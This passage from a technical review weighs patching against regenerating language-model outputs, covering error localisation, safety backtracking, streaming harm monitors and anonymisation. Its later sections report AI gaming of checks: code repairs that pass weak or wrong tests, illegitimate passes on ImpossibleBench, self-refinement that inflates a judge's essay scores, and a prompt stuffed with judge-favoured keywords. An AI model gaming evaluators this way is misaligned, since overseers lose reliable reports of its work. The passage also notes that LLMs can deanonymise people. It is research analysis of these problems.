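Some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and backtracking spoiled a few of these. This matters when most answers are already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects task, backtracking would raise 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower 99% accuracy to 92.8%. It is therefore safer to backtrack only with separate evidence that the final answer is wrong.

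Finding the first error was the harder part. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified its exact position, or the absence of any error, in 52.9% of cases. In simulations, backtracking worked well once the location was right about 60–70% of the time. Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution.

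*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) made errors easier to locate by having models write one complete step at a time. The model identified the first faulty step in its numbered solution, and the system backtracked to the step before it. The paper tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

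Larger models usually chose to regenerate from a point at or before the first error, so the part they kept was error-free. Regenerating from an error-free beginning produced a correct answer 2.7 times as often as regenerating from one that still contained an error. Part of that difference may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems, which are also easier to solve on a second try. The study used the consensus of three Claude models to locate the first error, and they agreed unanimously 68% of the time.

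When the models judged their own answers, the system corrected 10.8% of the wrong ones and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. A version that also gave the model its earlier criticism matched or beat two revision methods for all models with at least 14 billion parameters. Both of those methods revise an existing answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether backtracking would beat the same number of fresh attempts.

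The benefit may not carry over to coding agents. Shen and colleagues found that restarting a coding agent at the step a language model had marked as the first mistake did not help. A coding agent's work also depends on files and command results, so the first visible mistake may not be the best place to resume.

### Edits that spread through a codebase

Software can extract many of the dependencies in code because a program states which functions it uses. *CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) used these dependencies to work out which other parts of a repository an edit might affect.

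In the paper's example, a library for complex numbers changes so that one of its functions returns an object instead of a pair of numbers. The model edits a function called `func` to use the new version, and `func` now returns an object too. This patch is correct, but the project no longer builds because a function in another file, `process`, still expects a pair.

CodePlan handles this as a chain of small edits:

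1. Software maps the dependencies between functions, classes and other blocks of code.
2. The model edits one block, using related code and the earlier edits that made this one necessary.
3. Software puts the new block back into the repository and classifies the change. A change to what a function accepts or returns can affect every block that calls it.
4. Software adds the affected blocks to a list of pending edits, and the process repeats until the list is empty.
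5. A compiler or another checker examines the whole repository, and any errors start a new round.

A simpler system could make the first edit and then fix whatever errors the compiler reports. Bairi and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. If a function starts to return "false" where it used to return "true", the project may still build while code elsewhere behaves wrongly. The compiler can also report an error in the wrong place. If a correct edit makes a function inconsistent with an older definition it is supposed to match, the compiler reports the error in the edited function, and a model that follows the report may undo the edit.

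CodePlan was tested with GPT-4 on six repositories that needed related changes in 2 to 97 files. Five passed the final checks, compared with none when the model relied on error reports from a compiler or type checker. Both methods gave the model the same kind of surrounding information, so planning probably explains the difference. However, six repositories is a small sample, and GPT-4 is far weaker than today's coding agents, which can search for affected files themselves. The tasks were also planned changes rather than repairs, though a repair that alters what a function returns affects other code in the same way.

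Dependency analysis finds the parts of an output that depend on the flagged part, but not separate errors with the same cause. If a model invents a method name and uses it in two unrelated files, correcting one use gives no reason to inspect the other. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a test in which faulty code answers contained an average of just under two planted errors. A wrong setting might contradict a nearby line, while an invented method might be detectable only by checking a definition in another file.

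On code, their trained detector scored 0.60 out of 1 for marking the right characters, a measure that penalises both false flags and missed errors. The best general-purpose model they tried, with no training for the task, scored 0.22. With flags this incomplete, it is risky to assume that an output with one flag has only one fault. When the fault is an invented name, a plain text search can at least find its other uses.

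### When regeneration repeats the mistake

Regenerating the whole output discards every consequence of the old fault, but the fault may recur if its cause lies in the request, the source documents or the model's training. In the vaccine example, the model could misread a confusing log again and write a new summary with another false date and another wrong conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in their yes-or-no questions. When they had the models always choose the most likely next word, GPT-4's accuracy averaged only 16.6%. Error rates stayed similarly high when they added randomness, as a system does when it samples fresh attempts. The models made these errors because they answered "yes" or "no" before working anything out. When the researchers added the instruction "Let's think step by step", errors disappeared on a set of questions about US senators and fell to 10% or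 less on those about prime numbers.

Tyen and colleagues had the same difficulty when backtracking. The model often repeated a wrong step word for word, even with more randomness, so they gave it up to eight tries to produce a different one.

A simple model shows how a shared cause limits best-of-N. Suppose that a fraction q of requests have a cause that makes every attempt fail, and that on the others each attempt fails independently with probability p. The chance that all N attempts fail is:

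q + (1 − q) × p^N

If q is 0.2 and p is 0.5, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If all failures were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.4% of the time. With the shared cause, that figure drops to 79.9%, and more attempts can't raise it above 80%. Jaiswal and colleagues observed a similar pattern with images, where 16 fresh pictures succeeded far less often than expected from the single-picture rate.

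Regeneration works better when the cause is an unlucky early choice that the model doesn't always make. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings for each problem, used a scoring model to select the best 16, and completed only those. The most common final answer was about as accurate as when all 64 were completed, and the method used less than 30% of the tokens.

Comparing a few fresh attempts can help distinguish the two cases. If most of them contain the same false date, generating more is unlikely to help, and the system should change the request or supply clearer evidence. If the date varies, the original error was more likely due to chance. Even if the attempts agree on the correct date, they could all share another error, such as misapplying the two-day limit.

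## Is it safer to remove harmful or private passages or to write the answer anew?

When an answer serves a harmful request, discarding it is usually safer than editing it, because the harm is spread throughout the text. When a long and mostly harmless answer contains one harmful passage, a model can backtrack to just before the passage and keep the rest. For private information, the accuracy of the flags matters more than the choice between patching and rewriting. A reader can often identify someone from a text that contains no names, so a system first has to find the other details that identify them.

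### Restarting the whole answer

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset marker when their unfinished answer had become unsafe. Software then shows the user only the text after the marker. The model writes a complete new answer with the discarded text still in its context, so this is a form of revision, despite the paper's title.

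The training had two stages. In the first, the model received a request and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learned to continue with the marker and a safe answer. After this stage, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the test requests. In the second, the model was trained on pairs of answers that ranked resetting after an unsafe beginning above carrying on, and completing a safe answer above abandoning it for an unsafe one. Llama-3-8B then reset on 49.9% of the requests.

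The test used 1,033 requests, most of them for harmful content. Llama-3-8B with resets gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the requests, compared with 5.2% for a version with the same training data but no resets. The same classifier selected the training examples and judged the results, so the real improvement may be smaller. Some resets discarded safe text. On the test requests, users waited about a second longer for the first words of the final answer, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary questions.

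### Backtracking to just before the passage

BSAFE replaces a harmful passage without restarting the answer. To train it, Sel and colleagues had a larger model write 128,000 question-and-answer pairs in which the answer starts well, turns harmful and then gives a safe replacement for the harmful part. From these examples, smaller models learned to repeat the harmful passage word for word between two markers and then write the replacement. Each type of harm has its own markers, so an operator can make one type of correction rarer or switch it off. A medical researcher, for instance, might not want the model to remove medical information.

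The model corrects itself as it writes, so no later text exists yet that could depend on the harmful passage. Patching the passage is therefore the same as backtracking to its start.

Sel and colleagues compared BSAFE with resetting on 100 answers that began normally and had just turned harmful. Gemma 2 9B continued unsafely in 52% of cases without special training, 45% with reset training and 9% with BSAFE. The test answers had the same form as BSAFE's training examples, which gave it an advantage. Sel and colleagues attribute resetting's poor result to its difficulty with faults deep inside an answer. This is a failure to recover at the right moment, so it doesn't show that a completed restart produces less safe text. The comparison also didn't measure how much useful text each method preserved.

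BSAFE barely changed the models' scores on two mathematics tests, but *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) later found that training on the same kind of data made answers to chat requests worse. A stronger model preferred them to a standard model's answers only 28.2% of the time. Because the generated training answers were generic and of lower quality, the researchers instead inserted harmful passages into good answers. They then knew exactly where the model should return to and how the answer should continue, and the preference rate rose to 49.4%.

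Their new method, RLBF, also shortens the correction. The model names the type of harm and gives the number of tokens to delete, and software removes them from what the user sees. After learning this from examples, the model practises on its own answers while a critic model scores them:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, good continuation | +1 |
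| Harmful passage deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |
| Harmful passage left in place | −1 |

On harmful requests, standard models gave unsafe answers 24–28% of the time. The rate was 14–17% for models that had learned backtracking only from the improved examples, and 1–2% for models that had the additional practice. When one of the RLBF models could no longer backtrack, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the benefit came from the corrections themselves. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.3 points of the standard models'. These experiments did not include a model trained to reset, so the direct evidence that backtracking is safer than resetting is still the 100-example test.

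### When most of the answer is harmful

Patching an answer is useful only if enough of the text is worth keeping. If someone asks for a pamphlet that incites violence, even its harmless sentences introduce and connect the harmful ones.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for *From Judgment to Interference* that includes 12,677 harmful answers to harmful requests. A language model judged 46% of the sentences in those answers harmful, and the harmful words were spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. The dataset has only 160 harmful answers to harmless requests, but 40% of their sentences were also judged harmful. A single bad sentence in otherwise good text may therefore be less typical than is assumed in the argument for backtracking, although the researchers did not collect these answers to measure how often each case occurs in practice.

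*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that edits an answer while the model writes it. In one test, it changed about 63% of the tokens in harmful answers, yet some harmful concepts remained common. It also changed about 11% of the tokens in safe answers. Writing a harmful answer anew would lose little, since the edits change most of it anyway.

Another weakness of editing a finished text is that removing an insulting word can leave the insult intact. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, gave a small model 60 hostile or offensive texts. In one prompt, Park marked the harmful words and asked the model to rewrite only those (a patch), though nothing enforced the limit. In the other, the model could rewrite the whole sentence (a revision). Then 31 people compared the results without knowing which was which. The revision won on 39 texts and the patch on 15, with no clear winner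 on the other six.

Faulty flags don't explain the patches' losses, because the flags came from human annotations or the study's own materials. The most common reason for choosing a revision was that the patch had not removed enough of the harm (36% of those votes), and the most common reason for choosing a patch was that the revision had changed too much (42%). Patches did about as well as revisions on the texts that Park classed as strongly harmful, winning 14 to 13, but lost 26 to 1 on the milder ones. Park had no independent check on that classification and warns against using it as a rule for choosing a method.

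The result of an automatic score also depends on how it weighs reduced toxicity against similarity to the original. Park combined measures of the two on half of the texts. The patch won 87% of the comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity did. Someone therefore has to decide how much meaning to give up to remove more of the harm.

### What the reader has already seen

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. If a system checks only complete answers, it must either make the user wait or withdraw text that the user may have read. 404 Media reported that Microsoft's Copilot once stopped mid-sentence while explaining a slang term, deleted the whole explanation and suggested a different topic.

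Li, Sheng and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor reduces this exposure by checking answers as they are generated. It processes the request and each new token, estimates whether that token contributes to harm, and stops the answer after counting *k* harmful tokens. During training, a second component assessed the complete answers, and a penalty for disagreement between the two taught the monitor to predict whether an unfinished answer would become harmful.

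Detectors trained only on complete answers did badly on partial ones. The largest one in the comparison wrongly flagged 37% of harmless answers, while the monitor of the same size flagged 2% of them and caught 97% of harmful answers. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of these answers within the first 30% of their tokens. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so a reader would typically have received about 75 words before the monitor stopped the answer.

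A higher *k* causes fewer false alarms but lets more harm through. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. The test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers, and almost all the harmful ones responded to harmful requests, which provide an early warning. There would be no such warning before a single offensive remark late in an otherwise harmless answer.

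Briefly holding text back can prevent the exposure altogether. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) delays each sentence until a separate model has checked it, while the main model writes the next one. The checker flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) aims to intervene even earlier by estimating how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be.

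SentGuard also flagged 7.4% of safe answers. A system that discarded every flagged answer would lose all the good text in those cases, whereas backtracking might remove only a sentence. But backtracking needs a delay too. If a model can delete its last 50 tokens, the software has to hold back at least 50, or the user could read them before they are deleted.

### Why deleting names does not make a text anonymous

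Even finding the names can be difficult. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained detector found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from a source it had not been trained on, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. At 97%, a note with ten names still has a 26% chance of keeping at least one, if misses are independent. Recognizing other identifiers, such as a hospital's abbreviation or the name of one of its buildings, depends on local knowledge. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that developers of these tools have long preferred to delete too much because a missed identifier breaches privacy, while an unnecessary deletion only removes content.

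Deleting every name still leaves details that together can identify someone. Suppose a city has 10,000 nurses, 200 of them have twins, and one of those 200 keeps bees. A text that mentions a nurse in that city who has twins and keeps bees identifies that person. A dependency graph of the text would not reveal the problem, because the details are connected only through outside knowledge. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) says that "secrets have no borders" and warns that removing everything private might mean removing almost all the text.

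Language models have made such details easier to exploit. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) found that a model with internet access could identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations with high precision, matching what would take a human investigator hours.

### How much information survives

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured what someone could still learn from a collection of texts after it had been treated in different ways to protect privacy. They assumed this person already knew three facts about an individual, chosen at random from that individual's original record and reworded. Software used the facts to find the best-matching record in the treated collection, and a language model compared that record with the original, claim by claim.

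The table gives the results for medical case descriptions. Accuracy is the share of medical exam questions that a model answered correctly using the processed descriptions. Another model rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Treatment | Information still recoverable | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Delete identifiers with a commercial tool (patch) | 74% | 67% | 3.27 |
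| Replace sensitive spans with vaguer wording (patch) | 45% | 62% | 2.84 |
| Remove personal details, then paraphrase everything (revision) | 67% | 67% | 3.67 |
| Three rounds of guessing personal details and rewriting (revision) | 47% | 62% | 3.05 |
| Generate synthetic descriptions | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
| Generate synthetic descriptions with weak differential privacy | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |

The method recovered 85% of the information from untreated text (first row) and 74% from text treated with the commercial tool, so the tool reduced leakage by only 11 percentage points.

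The model answered 44% of the questions correctly with no description, so the loss of usefulness should also be measured against that baseline. The descriptions raised its score by 25 points. Deleting identifiers kept 23 of those points, replacing spans kept 18, and synthetic text kept 17.

Generating synthetic text is similar to writing the answer anew, because the generator doesn't see the old descriptions when it writes new ones. But it was trained on the old descriptions and can reproduce their contents. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise during training, so that no single record influences the output much. Even the weakest privacy setting in the study made the descriptions less useful than those generated without differential privacy. At the strictest setting, the description of one invented patient reported a normal physical examination, then widespread tenderness and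 an abdominal mass.

Which method was safer depended on the material. In a collection of chatbot conversations, replacing sensitive spans left 71% of the information recoverable, while synthetic text left 17%. The generator had less guidance for these conversations, so its versions differed more from the originals and matched their mix of topics less well.

### Using a rewrite to find what to patch

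Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested a method called AURA that combines rewriting with patching:

1. A model with web search lists the kinds of detail that could identify the person, in addition to eight standard ones such as age, occupation and location.
2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details, or until it reaches a limit.
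3. Software compares the rewrite with the original and flags every passage that changed.
4. A model writes several sets of replacements for the flagged passages only, and software inserts them into the original text.
5. The system chooses the version that reveals least, and uses the amount of useful content to break ties.

The final text is the original with patches, and the full rewrite serves mainly to locate the passages that need patching. The test used 53 real interviews about people's use of AI. An earlier automated search had linked each interview to a specific person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the treated versions. Usefulness was the share of 4,758 combinations of facts about the speakers and their views that a judge model could still recover. The AURA rows are for GPT-4.1.

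| Method | Interviews identified, by attacking model | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names, dates and similar identifiers (patch) | 26–40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions (revision) | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions (revision) | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (revision) | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight standard details (patch) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
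| AURA with the longer list (patch) | 0–6 | 72.0% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Repeated rewriting and the first version of AURA, which patches, used the same underlying model to look for the same eight details, so comparing them tests revision directly against patching. They protected about the same number of people, but patching kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful information, with large uncertainty (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 12.7 points). Expanding the list of details then reduced the number of people identified with almost no further loss of usefulness, which suggests that better flagging improved privacy more than the choice of repair method did.

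The detailed instructions for a single rewrite specified what to preserve as well as what to change. This rewrite was more useful than the minimal one but exposed about twice as many people. *Redakto* (2026) reports that redaction left most texts about as useful as before. The first row of the table shows how a text can stay useful and still reveal who wrote it.

AURA offers no formal guarantee. The strongest attacker still identified six of the 53 people with the longer list, and a future model might identify more from the same published text.

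A patch also leaves most of the author's writing style in place, which can help identify them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) compared synthetic posts with rewritten ones. Some rewrites stayed closer to the original meaning but also kept more of the author's writing habits, and the risk of recognition grew with the number of posts available from the same person. The synthetic method selected posts as a set to make them harder to link. Checking each post separately would miss the risk that they could be linked.

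## Do repairs chosen by an evaluator end up fooling it?

Repairs chosen by an evaluator can end up fooling it, and so can fresh attempts. If an evaluator accepts some faulty outputs, a system that keeps trying until something passes will sometimes deliver one, most often on hard tasks. Repair adds another risk because the model sees the evaluator's complaint and may satisfy it without correcting the fault. Researchers have observed this in code and in essays. But the main study of test-guided repair included no fresh attempts at the same failed tasks, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the model seeing the complaint.

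### How faulty outputs get through

Suppose a system generates fresh attempts until one passes. A fraction p of the attempts are correct, correct attempts always pass, and incorrect ones pass with probability f. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose f is 0.2, so one faulty output in five passes. If the model is right half the time, 83% of the accepted outputs are correct. If it is right 5% of the time, only 21% are. The evaluator is equally strict in both cases, but on the harder task there are 19 faulty attempts for every correct one, and about four of those 19 pass. More attempts raise the chance that an output passes, but they don't change these percentages.

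Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) developed this argument and tested it on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem, and used the benchmark's original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set as a held-out check. In one false pass, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

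Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger set. For many of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of fresh attempts could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

Accepted outputs also become less reliable with each attempt, because the easy tasks finish first. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 0.5), half are hard (p = 0.05), and f is 0.2 for both. Of the outputs accepted on the first attempt, 65% are correct. By the sixth attempt, 96% of the unfinished tasks are hard, and only 27% of the newly accepted outputs are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where the rate of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models.

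The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. If the harm is four times the benefit of a correct output, accepting outputs is worthwhile only when more than 80% of the accepted outputs are correct. With f at 0.2, the model would have to be right at least 44% of the time. At that ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit in the experiments was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even if computation was free. At high enough ratios, the best limit was zero attempts.

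A stricter evaluator can raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which more attempts can't do. On the hard task, lowering f from 0.2 to 0.01 raises that share from 21% to 84%. The same arithmetic applies to a security scanner that decides whether code may be released.

### What the complaint adds

A repair can change both p and f. To see the combined effect, it helps to write the formula as odds:

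odds that an accepted output is correct = p / ((1 − p) × f)

A useful complaint raises p, but it also reveals something about the evaluator's check. A model that fails to correct the fault may therefore still write something that passes, which raises f. Suppose revision raises p from 5% to 10% and f from 20% to 60%. The pass rate rises from 24% to 64% and twice as many attempts are correct, but the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 21% to 16%.

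Best-of-N can return only what the model writes without any hint from the evaluator, a limit that revisions don't have. If a model produces a particular exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 16 fresh attempts will contain it about 0.16% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a more general form of this limit using KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The divergence between the outputs that best-of-N selects and the model's usual outputs is at most ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 attempts.

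Restricting a prompt's length provides no comparable limit, since one added line can change a model's behaviour substantially. Wahi makes this point about instructions that a system reuses, but it also applies to a complaint in a revision prompt. This does not prove that revision is always riskier, because the evaluator's worst errors might involve outputs that the model already writes often. Fresh attempts would then find those errors too.

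### Code refined until it passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured false passes before and after repair on 449 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, a language model wrote a code change and a test based on the issue's description. If the change failed the test, a repair loop ran for up to 15 rounds. In each round, the model judged whether the code or the test was at fault and rewrote that part.

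When the loop rewrote code, it revised only the functions that the first attempt had changed. The held-out check consisted of the developers' tests for the issue and older tests of features that should still have worked.

| Model | Passed at first | Of these, wrong | Passed only after repair | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

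Eight repairs with Claude were correct, but the net gain was five issues. One of the eight had been correct before the loop began, and the loop turned two other correct changes into incorrect ones.

One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data (a common text format for structured data) in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, when valid JSON would be `{"foo": "bar"}`. The repair went as follows:

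1. The first attempt formatted the value with `prepare_value`, a function that Django already had. It failed the generated test, which checked only the value `{"foo": "bar"}`.
2. The revised code used `json.dumps`, a standard Python function that converts values to JSON. If the conversion failed, the page would show the placeholder for an empty field. This version passed.
3. The developers' test contained four values, including `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}`. JSON doesn't allow a pair as a key, so the conversion fails, and the developers expected the page to show the value in Python's notation.

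The revised code displays the empty placeholder for that last value. An administrator would see a blank where there is data, which is arguably worse than the wrong quotation marks. The generated test couldn't detect this because it contained only one example.

### Did the repair loop cause the false passes?

The loop ran only on issues where the first attempt had failed, and these were probably harder. The formula predicts a lower share of correct outputs on hard tasks even if f stays the same, so the difference between 21.8% and 63.6% does not show that the loop made false passes more likely.

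The absolute numbers are another reason for caution. Of the 220 issues that entered the loop with Claude, 14 ended in a false pass and 8 in a correct one. False passes were uncommon, but they made up most of the accepted repairs because correct repairs were even rarer. In four of Claude's 22 passes, the loop changed the test, so some passes may reflect an easier test instead of better code.

A direct comparison would make a series of fresh attempts at the same 220 issues, with the same tests and budget, and then apply the held-out check. If fewer of the accepted attempts were wrong than of the accepted repairs, the complaint would be a likely cause. Ahmed and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they varied how much information the model received. Along with the test, it normally received details such as the line of code probably at fault. The table shows how many changes passed after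 repair and how many of those were wrong.

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the extra information | 22 passed, 14 wrong | 22 passed, 13 wrong |
| The extra information and whether the test passed | 18 passed, 13 wrong | 17 passed, 12 wrong |
| Only whether the test passed | 14 passed, 8 wrong | 16 passed, 11 wrong |

Hiding the test reduced both false passes and correct repairs. The share of accepted changes that were wrong stayed between 57% and 72%, with no consistent trend in such small samples. If the model had mainly been writing code to match the visible test, hiding the test should have lowered that share sharply. Weak tests and difficult issues probably explain much of the result.

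Using the developers' own test for the issue in the loop helped more. Only 13 of the 223 passing changes with Claude were wrong, and 22 of the 194 with GPT-4o. The wrong changes passed the test for the issue but broke an existing feature. The benefit was still modest, as Claude resolved 243 issues, up from 229.

### When the complaint itself is wrong

Revision can also turn a correct program into a faulty one if the evaluator's complaint is mistaken. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 184 programming problems. The researchers ran the model's programs against four tests but had swapped the expected results of two of them, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and revised the whole program. Separate, unaltered tests measured whether the program was correct.

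| Model | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

With unaltered tests, Claude's programs improved from one revision to the next, so the false feedback probably caused its decline. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a wrong test, then undid the change when the next feedback came from a correct test.

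The models often treated the incorrect test as a sign that they had misunderstood the problem, and wrote a program that solved a different one. This accounted for 40 to 70% of most models' errors. They seldom inserted the expected answer for the failing case. A program that solves the wrong problem is harder to spot than an inserted answer, because it may be a sensible solution to that problem.

Training can make a model more or less likely to follow wrong tests. After ordinary training in writing and revising code, Qwen3 8B followed wrong tests 855 times, up from 229. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training reduced the count to 85. The model's accuracy then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas without those examples it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. On a separate benchmark with sound tests, the extra examples lowered the final score slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%, perhaps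 because the model had become less likely to act on reported errors.

A fresh attempt avoids this pressure because the model never sees the wrong test. But a system that generated programs until one passed all four tests would reject every correct program. Choosing the program that passed the most tests would be safer, though Chen and colleagues did not try it.

In a related problem, stronger models sometimes pass tests that conflict with their instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate of these illegitimate passes from 33% to 38%, while success on the ordinary versions of the tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

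### Overfitted patches before language models

Automatic program repair tools produced overfitted patches long before language models could write code. Early systems such as GenProg created many variants of a faulty program and used tests to guide the search. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies of the resulting patches.

In 2015, Qi and colleagues reran published patches. Some failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but broke the program's functions. The software that ran the tests was part of the problem. In one case, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used to help check its own test results.

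Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, used one set of tests to guide repairs and an independently written set to evaluate them. On small student programs, more thorough guiding tests led to patches that did better on the independent tests. Novice programmers, like the automated tools, also wrote patches that overfitted to the guiding tests.

A later study of two repair systems found that incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In the formula, p was tiny, so even a small f made most accepted patches wrong. A system that stopped at the first passing patch therefore usually stopped at a wrong one. Adding tests reduced overfitting in some experiments, but it could also reduce the number of correct repairs, because running the tests left less time for the search.

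### How many accepted patches are wrong today?

Recent audits suggest that many code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the benchmark's 500 issues. They first had a language model write tests for relevant code that the official tests never ran. They then had a model write deliberately wrong solutions that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

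The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%, of 11,041 changes that had passed the official tests. These changes came from the 30 top-ranked agents. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

One of the issues required changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' solution converts the password to text, because it has to be text. The official test used only a password that was already text, and 25 changes without the conversion passed it. The strengthened test also used other values, such as a number, and those changes failed it.

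A stronger test that depends on details of the developers' solution can also reject correct code. Wu and colleagues note that the *SWE-ABS* team had to revise or remove new tests for 53 issues for this reason. In another audit, PatchDiff, 260 of 877 accepted changes behaved differently from the developers' solutions on generated tests. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's issues, chosen because models performed inconsistently on them. The engineers found official tests that required a particular implementation or something not mentioned in the issue.

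The agents didn't have access to the official tests while working, so these audits measure weaknesses in the tests more than any tendency of repairs to exploit them. But the audits also affect how to read the repair experiments, because Ahmed and colleagues used official tests from the same benchmark as their held-out check. If those tests also miss faults, both of the false-pass rates they reported for Claude, 21.8% and 63.6%, could be too low. The rates could also be too high if the tests rejected some correct changes.

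### Essay scores that rose as quality fell

Prose has no equivalent of a test suite, so the evaluator is often another language model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly rewrite 23 human-written college application essays to satisfy such an evaluator. In each of five rounds, one copy of the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and a second copy revised it by rewriting the whole essay.

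Three people scored each version using the same written criteria, and nobody rated more than one version from the same sequence. With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising.

When GPT-3.5 judged each essay separately, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human raters' scores, so a difference in taste alone does not explain the inflation. The inflation appeared mainly when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge based on the same model make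 the same mistakes about quality, and that shared context strengthens this effect.

The results suggest that having the judge score each version in a new conversation is an easy precaution. The researchers tested only revision, so the results don't show whether essays written from scratch would have fared better.

GPT-4 was less affected. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now obsolete. The results with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on wrong tests show that an evaluator can still mislead newer models, although those experiments involved code.

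*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an automatic optimiser revised the prompt for a system that identifies defects in software. The judge of the system's written explanations gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. According to Wahi, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

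The optimiser revised the system's instructions, not an individual output. Because the system applies those instructions to every later task, an exploit in them can spread to all later answers instead of affecting only one repaired answer. Adjusting the judge created another problem, as it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set of examples used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set.

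### Why more candidates can produce a worse winner

Best-of-N has its own form of this problem, called over-optimisation. The evaluator is usually a reward model, a model trained to score outputs. As N grows, the chosen output's score keeps rising, but its true quality can rise and then fall.

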